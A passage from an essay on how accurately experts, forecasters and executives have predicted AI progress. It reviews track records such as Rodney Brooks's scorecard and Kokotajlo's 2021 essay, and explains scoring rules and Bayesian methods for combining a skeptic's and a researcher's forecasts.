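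A third result solves only half of a problem. In November a committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half, known as the mass gap, is still open. The physicist Edward Witten said the proof followed a route that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban laid out in the 1980s, and that ten Balabans would have completed it by the 1990s. He sees no such route for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off. This difference matters for judging engineering difficulty because AI systems may quickly get through a huge amount of work when the route is known, yet still be slow when nobody knows what work is needed.

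Even if full acceptance takes several years, the surveyed researchers' median was more than two decades too late. Other forecasters were also surprised. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Spread evenly, that is roughly 6% a year, so these experts would have thought such a result unlikely before the end of 2026. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

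Forecasters who answered a stricter question may still prove about right. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters. The Riemann proof may not qualify because Alpöge gave guidance, and journals are slow to publish. A skeptic and a researcher could both claim they were right about mathematics by citing different questions.

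### The expert panel and the faster trend

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has collected monthly forecasts from several hundred experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public, since mid-2025. Because it covers many subjects and repeats some questions, it can show how forecasters change their minds as well as whether they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts, from a survey in April and May 2026, for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, up from 1.5 hours at the time. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's year-end median and within 25 minutes of the other two.

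The experts' longer forecast was odder because, combined with their forecast for 2026, it implied that the trend would continue for eight months and then slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. Going from 3.4 to eight hours takes only 1.2 more doublings, and if those take until 2030, each one takes more than two years. These are medians for separate questions, so perhaps no single expert made both forecasts, but nothing in the forecasts for 2026 explains the slowdown.

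Superforecasters gave 2028 for the same milestone. They had expected slower progress than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but now they expected faster progress. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. Superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI for several years, but they may not continue to be.

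Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with events. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was also above average, at 23% for the end of 2026, but the score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

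The faster trend since 2024 surprised many forecasters. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible at the time. A forecaster who thinks two trends are equally likely will usually predict something between them, and that prediction will be too slow if the faster trend continues.

He also misjudged how test scores grow. A score can't rise above 100%, so steady improvement in ability produces small gains at first, then large ones, then small ones again. One way to allow for this is to track the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. In 2025 the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds by about 34. The same multiplication in 2026 would bring the score to 96%, while adding another 39 percentage points would bring it to only 79%. In September the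 score was already close to 96%. The right curve is easy to choose in hindsight, but it was clear beforehand that a straight line doesn't suit a score that can't exceed 100%.

Todd's review has a slant, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own errors alongside other people's, and he includes a forecast of his that may have been too optimistic, that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026. He also notes that he and most other forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic growth and employment by now.

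### Does the error depend on what people forecast?

The cases so far suggest that, in recent years, forecasters have usually underestimated how soon AI would handle well-specified tasks, such as tests and proofs, and have often overestimated how soon it would replace workers or operate products by itself. Patel similarly thinks that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI early, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it late.

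Different people made the two kinds of forecast, so the difference may come from the forecasters rather than the subject. The forecasts about tests mostly come from panels that answered questions someone else had chosen, while those about jobs and agents mostly come from company heads and famous scientists who chose what to predict. Perhaps executives are optimistic about everything and panels are cautious about everything. To find out, the same people have to make both kinds of forecast.

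Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a forecasting survey of 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was much more optimistic than most AI researchers.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
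| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (short computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

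The survey's benchmark forecasts were fairly good. Participants predicted too little progress on Cybench and OSWorld and too much on SWE-Bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified to 24% and 71.7% while the survey was under way, which made those two easier to predict. So benchmark progress does not always surprise people, at least those who already expect it to be rapid. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

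Revenue goes against the pattern. Many participants assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold, measured from a more accurate starting figure of $6.4 billion. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. People paid for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI becomes useful slowly.

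AI tools can earn revenue without replacing workers. A company can buy one for every programmer without dismissing any of them, and the tool can be worth its price even if somebody has to check everything it produces. Hinton's forecast and the promises of self-driving cars could come true only if machines did the work without a person. The evidence better fits a narrower pattern, in which people have been too optimistic about machines working unsupervised and too pessimistic about how much customers will pay for tools that help them work.

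Two other collections of forecasts give the original pattern some support. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no bias across all the questions combined. When the questions were split by category, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, but that could be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters underestimated AI and overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, which both require building expensive plants.

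Early forecasts about tasks don't follow the pattern. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, yet Simon and Newell predicted a computer champion thirty years too early. Grace and colleagues compared the dates researchers gave for 18 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2023 surveys, and found that 15 had moved later. Some tasks may have been harder than researchers thought in 2016, though some respondents in 2023 may not have known what systems could already do. Underestimating progress on well-specified tasks may be typical of the years since 2021, when one technology improved at many tasks at once, rather than a permanent habit of forecasters.

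The evidence about replacement has a different weakness. AI has not replaced radiologists or most other workers, so only forecasts that gave early dates can be called wrong so far, as was the case for human-level AI in 2012. If AI systems replace many programmers in 2029, forecasts of 2040 will have been too pessimistic, and the pattern of excessive optimism will look much weaker.

The wording of a question can also cause forecasting errors. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing, and the other half for the probability that such machines would exist by given years. The first group's answers put the date 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. A gap that large could hide a real difference between how people forecast tasks and jobs.

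The 500-hour software project in the invented example resembles the milestones on which forecasters were recently too pessimistic, because it ends in a clear test, the client's acceptance, and doesn't require any firm to replace workers. This is a reason to think the skeptic's 11% is low. But the system also has to work for the whole project without human help, as it did in the failed promises about agents and self-driving cars, and this counts against the researcher's 60%. The project is more like the milestones if it comes with thorough tests, as the Bun port did.

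## How much weight a track record deserves

When a skeptic and a researcher cannot settle a disagreement using the evidence, they may compare their past forecasts instead. Some people forecast better than others, but showing this requires forecasts on many separate questions, and most records of AI forecasts cover few.

### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or just unlucky. A scoring rule gives each forecast a number, and averaging these numbers over many questions reduces the effect of luck. The best-known rule, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The logarithmic score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, and someone who always says 50% gets a Brier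 score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69.

Forecasters do best under both rules by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes 60% therefore expects to score 0.24 by reporting 60% and 0.33 by reporting 90%. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at *p* = *q*.

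Simpler scoring rules can reward exaggeration. If the score were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, with lower scores being better, someone who believes an event is 60% likely would expect to score 0.48 by honestly forecasting 60% but 0.40 by forecasting 100%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster considered very unlikely. For the Olympiad gold medal in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% give similar Brier scores, 0.95 and 0.84, but logarithmic scores of 3.8 and 2.5. A forecast of 0% would have given a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) objects to squared error for a related reason. Earlier analysts had used it to fit curves to AI researchers' answers, and one curve turned a 90% chance into 99.98%.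 The squared error was only 0.01, although the odds changed several hundredfold.

### Five questions or one

In another invented example, the skeptic and the researcher have answered the same five yes-or-no questions about whether certain AI events would happen. The skeptic gave each event a 20% chance, and the researcher gave each a 60% chance. Three of the five events happened.

| | Skeptic | Researcher | Always 50% |
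|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average logarithmic score | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Probability of these exact results | 0.5% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

The researcher's forecasts were better than the skeptic's. The researcher gave three times the skeptic's probability to each of the three events that happened (60% against 20%), and half the skeptic's probability to each of the other two not happening (40% against 80%). The results are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ = 6.75 times as probable on the researcher's numbers as on the skeptic's. This figure is a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly evidence favors one claim over another. Someone who had thought the two sets of numbers equally likely to be right would now be 87% confident in the researcher's.

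That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researcher barely beat someone who knew nothing about AI and said 50% every time. Also, if one of the three events had missed its deadline by a week, the ratio would have been 3 × 3 × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 1.1, and the record would hardly favor either forecaster.

Multiplying the five numbers also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that all five depend on whether one fast trend continues. If it slows, none of the events happens, and if it continues, each has a 75% chance. The researcher's 60% then implies an 80% chance that the trend continues, and the skeptic's 20% implies about 27%. Once any of the events has happened, we know that the trend continued. The researcher thought that was three times as likely as the skeptic did, and they agree about everything else, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The ratio would be the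 same if there had been only one question and its event had happened.

Fifty questions about that trend would also give a ratio of 3. If each event still had a 5% chance of happening in a slowdown, five questions would give a ratio of 3.6, which is slightly more evidence than one question provides. Real AI questions are often linked in this way. The tournament's four resolved AI questions covered different tests, but much the same research drove progress on all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged that research would probably get all four wrong.

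### How a good record can mislead

People remember successful forecasts without considering who else was forecasting. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right. Among fifty such people, there is a 94% chance that at least one will get eight or more right and look like an expert.

Retelling can make a track record look even better. *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which preceded *AI 2027*, "He got it all right" before noting several errors. Williams contrasts the 2021 scenario with the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast on the Olympiad. That compares one side's famous success with the other's famous failure, though Williams uses it only to suggest that the record "seems to favour" those who expect fast progress. Forecasters can even get credit before a question is settled. In a 2026 interview, Kokotajlo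 counted Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among those who had been most right, because Legg had predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

Vague claims make a track record look better because a friendly grader can usually find something that fits them. Probabilities and clear conditions make this harder. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checks ten of their own predictions. One apparently gave an 80% chance that AI would not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. It seems to have failed by June, when an AI system finished one of the games in about 50 hours. About one in five predictions made at 80% should fail, so this miss is not embarrassing, but the forecaster cannot explain it away, and it adds 0.64 to the total that is averaged to give the Brier score.

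Forecasters who choose their own questions can get excellent Brier scores by choosing easy ones, such as whether a robot will win a Nobel Prize this year. The fair comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions, or between a forecaster and a simple rule such as "nothing changes".

Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. Brooks recalls in his January 2026 scorecard that in 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about how people price it. He now thinks that was wise. The same caution applies to treating a good record on self-driving cars as evidence about programming.

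### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has one of the most careful records on the skeptical side. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen. Others give a year by which it will, and a few are marked "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He says he has left the text unchanged, but the date for a first restricted driverless taxi service differs by a year between his 2021 and 2026 copies. The difference does not affect his grade.

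Brooks was right about several things that many people expected sooner. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Some readers took offense at his pessimism, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also predicted that AI's "next big thing" would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. Language models fit this prediction well, since the key paper appeared in 2017. But Brooks admits he had no idea that language models would be the next big thing, and at the start of 2023 he still expected a different approach.

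In 2026 he judged that he had been "a little too optimistic". For example, he had expected that by 2025 people would be using conversational agents that remember long-term context without falling into repetitive patterns, and he counts this as a miss. He also says that robots that deliver packages to the door or help elderly people out of bed are further away than he thought.

The form of Brooks's predictions makes them hard to get wrong. "No earlier than 2032" is wrong only if the event happens before 2032, and it stays right if the event takes another century. Brooks (2026) acknowledges this in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, where he calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic" but expects to mark them as not wrong when they arrive. A skeptic who puts a late enough date on everything will look accurate for many years. The predictions also lack probabilities,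 so readers can't tell how much confidence each date deserved.

His record also depends heavily on how he grades the most important case. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years earlier than he predicted. But he did not mark himself wrong, because people help the cars remotely and the service is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. He put the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for results that resemble what companies promised but arrive in a different form.

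His objection is reasonable when applied to what companies promised, a car that needs no human help. It is less reasonable as a judgment of his whole record, because passengers are getting most of what he said they would have to wait for. He has also accepted a looser standard for another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers, then declared the prediction correct eighteen months early because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in 2027. By November it was in fifteen. He will probably still be right about the fifty cities, but if services with remote helpers count there, his prediction for 2032 looks much too pessimistic.

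Brooks made his worst error about AI outside his scored tables. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) wrote that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, produced random rants that "will not let it be part of any serious product". Within two years OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, which used a descendant of GPT-3. He gave this claim no date and no row in the tables, so it never counted against him. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times quoted a similar remark, that an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". No such winter has come, but he set no deadline for it.

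Brooks's views on how slowly machines spread in streets, homes and hospitals deserve considerable weight, but his record on language models is much weaker. The hypothetical 500-hour project is entirely software, so his success in forecasting taxis and electric cars gives little reason to trust his judgment of it.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*, from August 2021, is a year-by-year story. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He gave no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly. He also asked critics to compare his story with an equally detailed one of their own from 2021. This is fair, because a long story is bound to contain mistakes that a short, cautious forecast would not.

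*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluation gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of claims that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's claims build on guesses about the year before.

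The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and had to count statements such as "The hype is building" as predictions. He also changed several grades after talking to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*. But he rated how hard each claim had been to predict, from common knowledge to something no trend pointed to. These ratings are useful because a success is stronger evidence when most people thought it unlikely. If Kokotajlo gave a claim a 50% chance and most people gave it 10%, a success favors his judgment over theirs by a factor of five, while a failure counts against it by less than a factor of two.

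Several of his successes were surprising in this way. He predicted that companies would earn back the cost of training their models within about a year, and that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations. For 2025, he wrote that developers would stop trying to impress people with larger models and instead run models for longer, in groups he called "bureaucracies". This resembles today's reasoning models and teams of agents. He also wrote that AI assistants would become useful for serious work in 2026 without yet speeding up economic growth.

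Kokotajlo's errors were mostly about society and the supply of chips. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse. He thought chatbots would have reached most of their users by then, so growth would slow. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories, with conservative Christians running their own email and social network. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he concedes that he was basically wrong about propaganda, though he thinks its true extent is hard to measure.

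Kokotajlo sometimes predicted a result correctly but was wrong about how it would come about. He thought agents would emerge from training language models on games, starting with the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025. But an AI system was already playing Diplomacy well in 2022, and companies trained their agents mainly on mathematics, programming and web research. A forecaster who gets the year right but is wrong about the method may have been lucky, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

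We can't compute a Brier score without the missing probabilities, and any estimate depends on how confident we guess he was. He scores 0.20 if we guess 70% for each of the 26 claims with a clear grade, and 0.24 if we guess 95%, which is almost the same as always saying 50%.

Collier also asked how far the essay should move a reader toward believing *AI 2027*. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," Kokotajlo answered. He explained that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead but covers more technological change. For the 2021 essay to be right, language models had to become chatbots, then reason at length, then act as agents. *AI 2027* also requires models that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs, and AI research that speeds itself up. His record is good evidence that he can predict the next step of an existing technology, but weaker evidence about a process that nobody has yet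 observed. The 500-hour project mostly depends on such a next step, so the essay deserves more weight in judging that project than in an argument about runaway progress.

### Correcting a forecast instead of discounting it

A forecaster whose dates are always too early in the same way can still be useful, because a listener can correct them. Todd found that what company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, so a listener might double their waiting times. If an executive says at the end of 2026 that something will take a year, the corrected date is the end of 2028.

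A factor for stretching promised timelines is too small if it comes only from promises that were eventually kept. Musk's promise of a million robotaxis has no factor yet because it hasn't been fulfilled, and leaving it out makes executives' timelines look more accurate. Doubling the promised time may also be too little for some projects. In 2018 SpaceX was saying it would land cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks replied that it would happen no earlier than 2026, which doubled the wait from four years to eight. At the start of 2026, the rocket intended for the mission had still not reached orbit.

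The correction fails when the forecaster has already made it. Suppose an executive first guesses six months but, after several embarrassing misses, doubles that and announces twelve. If twelve is right, a listener who doubles it again will be a year too late. Steinhardt's forecasts for the second year of his contest were already about right, so raising them to allow for the first year's error would have made them worse. It therefore helps to ask forecasters how they reached a number and whether they have changed their method since their last mistake.

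The correction also fails when the pace changes. Suppose a forecaster assumed that METR's time horizon doubles every seven months during a period when it was doubling every four. Their waiting times were too long by a factor of 7/4. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours, they would expect a 50% horizon of 500 hours after 35 months, which the correction reduces to 20 months. But 20 months is right only if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. If it returns to doubling every seven, the original 35 months was right. Correcting for past error can therefore depend on assuming that the faster pace will continue, which the two sides dispute.

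Probabilities are even harder to correct from a short record. In the invented example, the skeptic gave each of five events a 20% chance, and three happened. The observed odds were therefore 3 to 2, six times the skeptic's 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds behind the skeptic's 11% for the 500-hour project by six would raise that forecast to 43%. If only two of the five events had happened, the same method would give 25%. Because one result changes the corrected forecast by 18 percentage points, the correction deserves little weight.

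### Weighting experts by performance

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out a more formal way to use track records in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). His method is mainly for quantities, such as costs or dates. Experts first answer test questions whose answers the organizers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

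The organizers then score each expert on statistical accuracy, or how well the true values fit the expert's stated ranges, and on how narrow those ranges are. An expert who gives 90% ranges and sees five of ten true values fall outside them scores very badly on accuracy, because someone whose ranges were right would miss that many only about once in 600 tries. Narrowness matters because an expert could always be accurate by saying that a project will take between a day and a century. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, except that experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight, however famous they are. The organizers take a weighted average of the remaining forecasts.

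Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in 2017. When they used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies. That comparison favors performance weights, so they also set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest. Performance weights then won in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. They won because their ranges were narrower, while equal weights were still somewhat more accurate. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, had questioned in 2008 whether the method beats a simple average on new questions, and the 2017 results only partly resolve his doubt. They are good evidence that performance weighting can help, though Cooke invented the method.

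Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI because nobody has a stock of 500-hour projects that AI systems completed alone. Organizers could ask about next year's benchmark scores, but Cooke's accuracy score is calculated as if questions were independent, and one unexpected change in the trend could put ten answers out of range together. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk. Test questions that resemble the project may work better for a 2028 deadline, which is much closer than those risks. The skeptic and the researcher could forecast how many hours of unsupervised AI work clients will accept within six months in several fields, such as accounting software, games and scientific computing.

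## Combining two bodies of evidence into one probability

A good track record is a reason to give a forecaster more weight, but it isn't enough to decide how to combine the forecasts of two competent people who know different things. In the invented example, the skeptic has studied how AI systems fail on long projects, while the researcher has seen a system that the public hasn't. If we know only their forecasts for the 500-hour project, 11% and 60%, taking the midpoint can be a mistake because each forecast leaves out what the other forecaster knows.

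### Bayes' rule in odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 20% therefore means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't.

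Suppose the skeptic and the researcher both start at 20%, or odds of 0.25, perhaps because a fifth of comparable promises about automation came true on time. The skeptic's evidence is half as probable if the project will succeed as if it won't, so it halves the odds to 0.125, or 11%. The researcher's evidence is six times as probable if the project will succeed, so it raises the odds to 1.5, or 60%. They disagree because each has seen only part of the evidence, not because either has reasoned badly.

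Someone who has both parts of the evidence can multiply the starting odds by both ratios if the two parts are independent given the outcome. That is, if we already knew whether the project would succeed, learning the skeptic's evidence would not change the probability of the researcher's evidence. The odds are then 0.25 × ½ × 6 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
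| Average of the two probabilities | 36% |
| Average of the two log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) | 30% |
| All the evidence, from a shared start of 20% | 43% |

The average in log-odds is the lowest because it gives each forecaster's evidence only part of its weight. It produces odds of √(0.125 × 1.5) ≈ 0.43, which is the starting odds multiplied by √3 instead of 3. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* describes this method as an average of the experts' evidence. But independent evidence should add up. If two researchers had each moved from 20% to 60% on independent evidence, either average would stay at 60%, while multiplying their two ratios of 6 to get 36 would support 90%.

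Both averages also leave out the shared probability the forecasters started from. Forecasts of 11% and 60% imply different evidence depending on that starting probability.

| Shared starting point | Skeptic's ratio | Researcher's ratio | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 13.5 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 6 | 43% |
| 30% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 1.5 | 16% |

In the first row, even the skeptic has become slightly more optimistic than at the start, so both bodies of evidence raise the probability and the combined answer is higher than either forecast. The 43% therefore depends heavily on the 20%, which is a reason to ask both forecasters what probability they would have given before they looked at the details.

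### Evidence that both sides already have

The right way to combine forecasts depends on whether the forecasters have the same information. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) contrast two extreme cases. When everyone has the same information but interprets it differently, they favor geometric pooling, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging the log-odds. When each person has private information on top of a shared background, they multiply the probabilities and divide by the shared starting probability, so that the background counts only once. For the invented project, this gives 0.111 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.333 for success and 0.889 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.444 for failure. Rescaling these to sum to 1 again gives a 43% probability of success.

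Dietrich and List think the plain average can be a fair compromise, for instance on a committee whose members all deserve an equal say, but not a good way to use evidence. One of its faults is that the final probability depends on whether people average their forecasts before or after learning new evidence. Suppose a new public test result has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the skeptic and the researcher average first and then update on the result, they end up at 62%. If they update first, they move to 27% and 82%, which average to 55%. Averaging in log-odds gives 57% in either order.

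Most real disputes fall between the two extremes. Suppose both forecasters have taken account of METR's rising time horizons, which have a ratio of 2. The skeptic's ratio of ½ is then 2 × ¼ and the researcher's ratio of 6 is 2 × 3, so multiplying ½ by 6 counts the time horizons twice. Counting them once gives 2 × ¼ × 3 = 1.5, which lowers the combined probability from 43% to 27%.

Overlap can also raise the answer. If the researcher already knew about every failure on the skeptic's list, the ratio of 6 includes those failures, so the skeptic's forecast adds nothing and the combined answer is the researcher's 60%. By the same reasoning, the combined answer is 11% if the skeptic had already seen and allowed for the researcher's results. So one of the most useful questions to ask a researcher is whether they had allowed for the skeptic's list before they said 60%.

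People who combine many forecasts often correct for evidence lost in averaging by "extremizing" the average, which usually means pushing it away from 50%. How far to push it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats each forecaster as holding part of a larger body of information, and treats no overlap and complete overlap as unrealistic extremes. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average needs little extremizing when the forecasters are close collaborators and a great deal when the forecasts come from widely different sources. By that standard, an average of 60% needs a smaller correction if it comes from five engineers at one laboratory who all say 60% than if it comes from an engineer, an economist and a client who all say 60%.

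But extremizing in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse. The average of the skeptic's and the researcher's forecasts in log-odds is 30%. Doubling its log-odds distance from 50% lowers it to 16%, whereas all the evidence together supports 43%, which is the result of doubling its log-odds distance from the 20% where they started.

### How much evidence lies behind a number

Even evidence from separate sources may not be independent in the required sense. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the example of a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. By Laplace's rule, someone who sees a head gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and someone who sees a tail gives it 1/3. If they know that each has tossed once, they can exchange these numbers and agree on 1/2.

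But someone who sees three heads in four tosses also says 2/3, so you can't tell from the probability alone how many tosses it is based on. Suppose the first person has tossed once and seen a head, while the second has tossed ten times and seen three heads. They again say 2/3 and 1/3. Together they have seen four heads in eleven tosses, which makes the chance of another head 5/13, or 38%. Multiplying their likelihood ratios, 2 and ½, would wrongly give 50%. The odds calculation fails here because the tosses are evidence about the next toss only through what they show about the coin's bias.

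Evidence about AI probably has the same structure. Past failures and unreleased results both bear on the 500-hour project partly because both are evidence of how fast AI systems are improving, which is unknown. If the skeptic has followed hundreds of failures over several years of new models and the researcher has seen one impressive demonstration, the skeptic's evidence deserves more weight than the ratio of ½ suggests. The same is true of the researcher's evidence if the researcher has the long series and the skeptic has anecdotes. The 43% is best read as the answer under one clear set of assumptions.

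### Evidence the researcher cannot show

So far, the person combining the forecasts has taken the researcher's ratio of 6 at face value. But an outsider who cannot see the results has only the researcher's report of them. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the philosopher Kelly compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper. Red litmus paper is evidence of acid because the paper would probably not be red otherwise. Similarly, a person's belief is evidence to the extent that they probably would not hold it if it were false.

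Suppose an insider on the invented project would report very promising internal results 90% of the time if the project were going to succeed, and 45% of the time if it weren't. The report's likelihood ratio is then 0.90/0.45 = 2. Combining it with the skeptic's evidence gives odds of 0.25 × ½ × 2 = 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. That is down from 43% and the same as the probability both forecasters started with.

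The insider need not be very dishonest for the ratio to fall from 6 to 2. Suppose results as good as the researcher's would appear 84% of the time if the project were going to succeed and 14% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 6. If insiders reported such results only when they had them, their reports would have the same ratio. Now suppose that insiders without such results would still give the same glowing report 36% of the time, out of hope, loyalty or a misreading of the data. Glowing reports would then appear about 90% of the time if the project were going to succeed and 45% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 2. The report loses most of its value as evidence because insiders lack good results more often when the project is going to fail, so exaggeration adds more glowing reports in that case.

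The researcher's 60% can still be reasonable, because the researcher knows what the results were and doesn't have to allow for the chance that a report of them was invented or exaggerated. An outsider, who does have to allow for that, can reasonably stay at 20% on the same day.

More insider reports strengthen the evidence only up to a point. If three insiders describe the same results, and each might exaggerate independently of the others, the ratio rises to 4.7 and the combined answer to 37%. The ratio can't rise above 6 however many insiders speak, because they are all describing one set of results. If they exaggerate together, because they work for the same company and own its shares, three reports are no stronger evidence than one. An outside evaluator who would wrongly confirm the results only 5% of the time gives a ratio of 4.6, nearly as high as the three independent insiders. This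 is why it helps to let a group such as METR look at internal data, even if it can publish only its conclusion.

The absence of a glowing report can be stronger evidence than its presence. With the rates above, an insider would fail to give one 10% of the time if the project were going to succeed and 55% of the time if it weren't. Its absence therefore divides the odds of success by 5.5, while its presence only doubles them. This holds only if the insider was free to speak, since a confidentiality agreement would keep them silent whether or not the project was going to succeed.

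### Aumann's theorem

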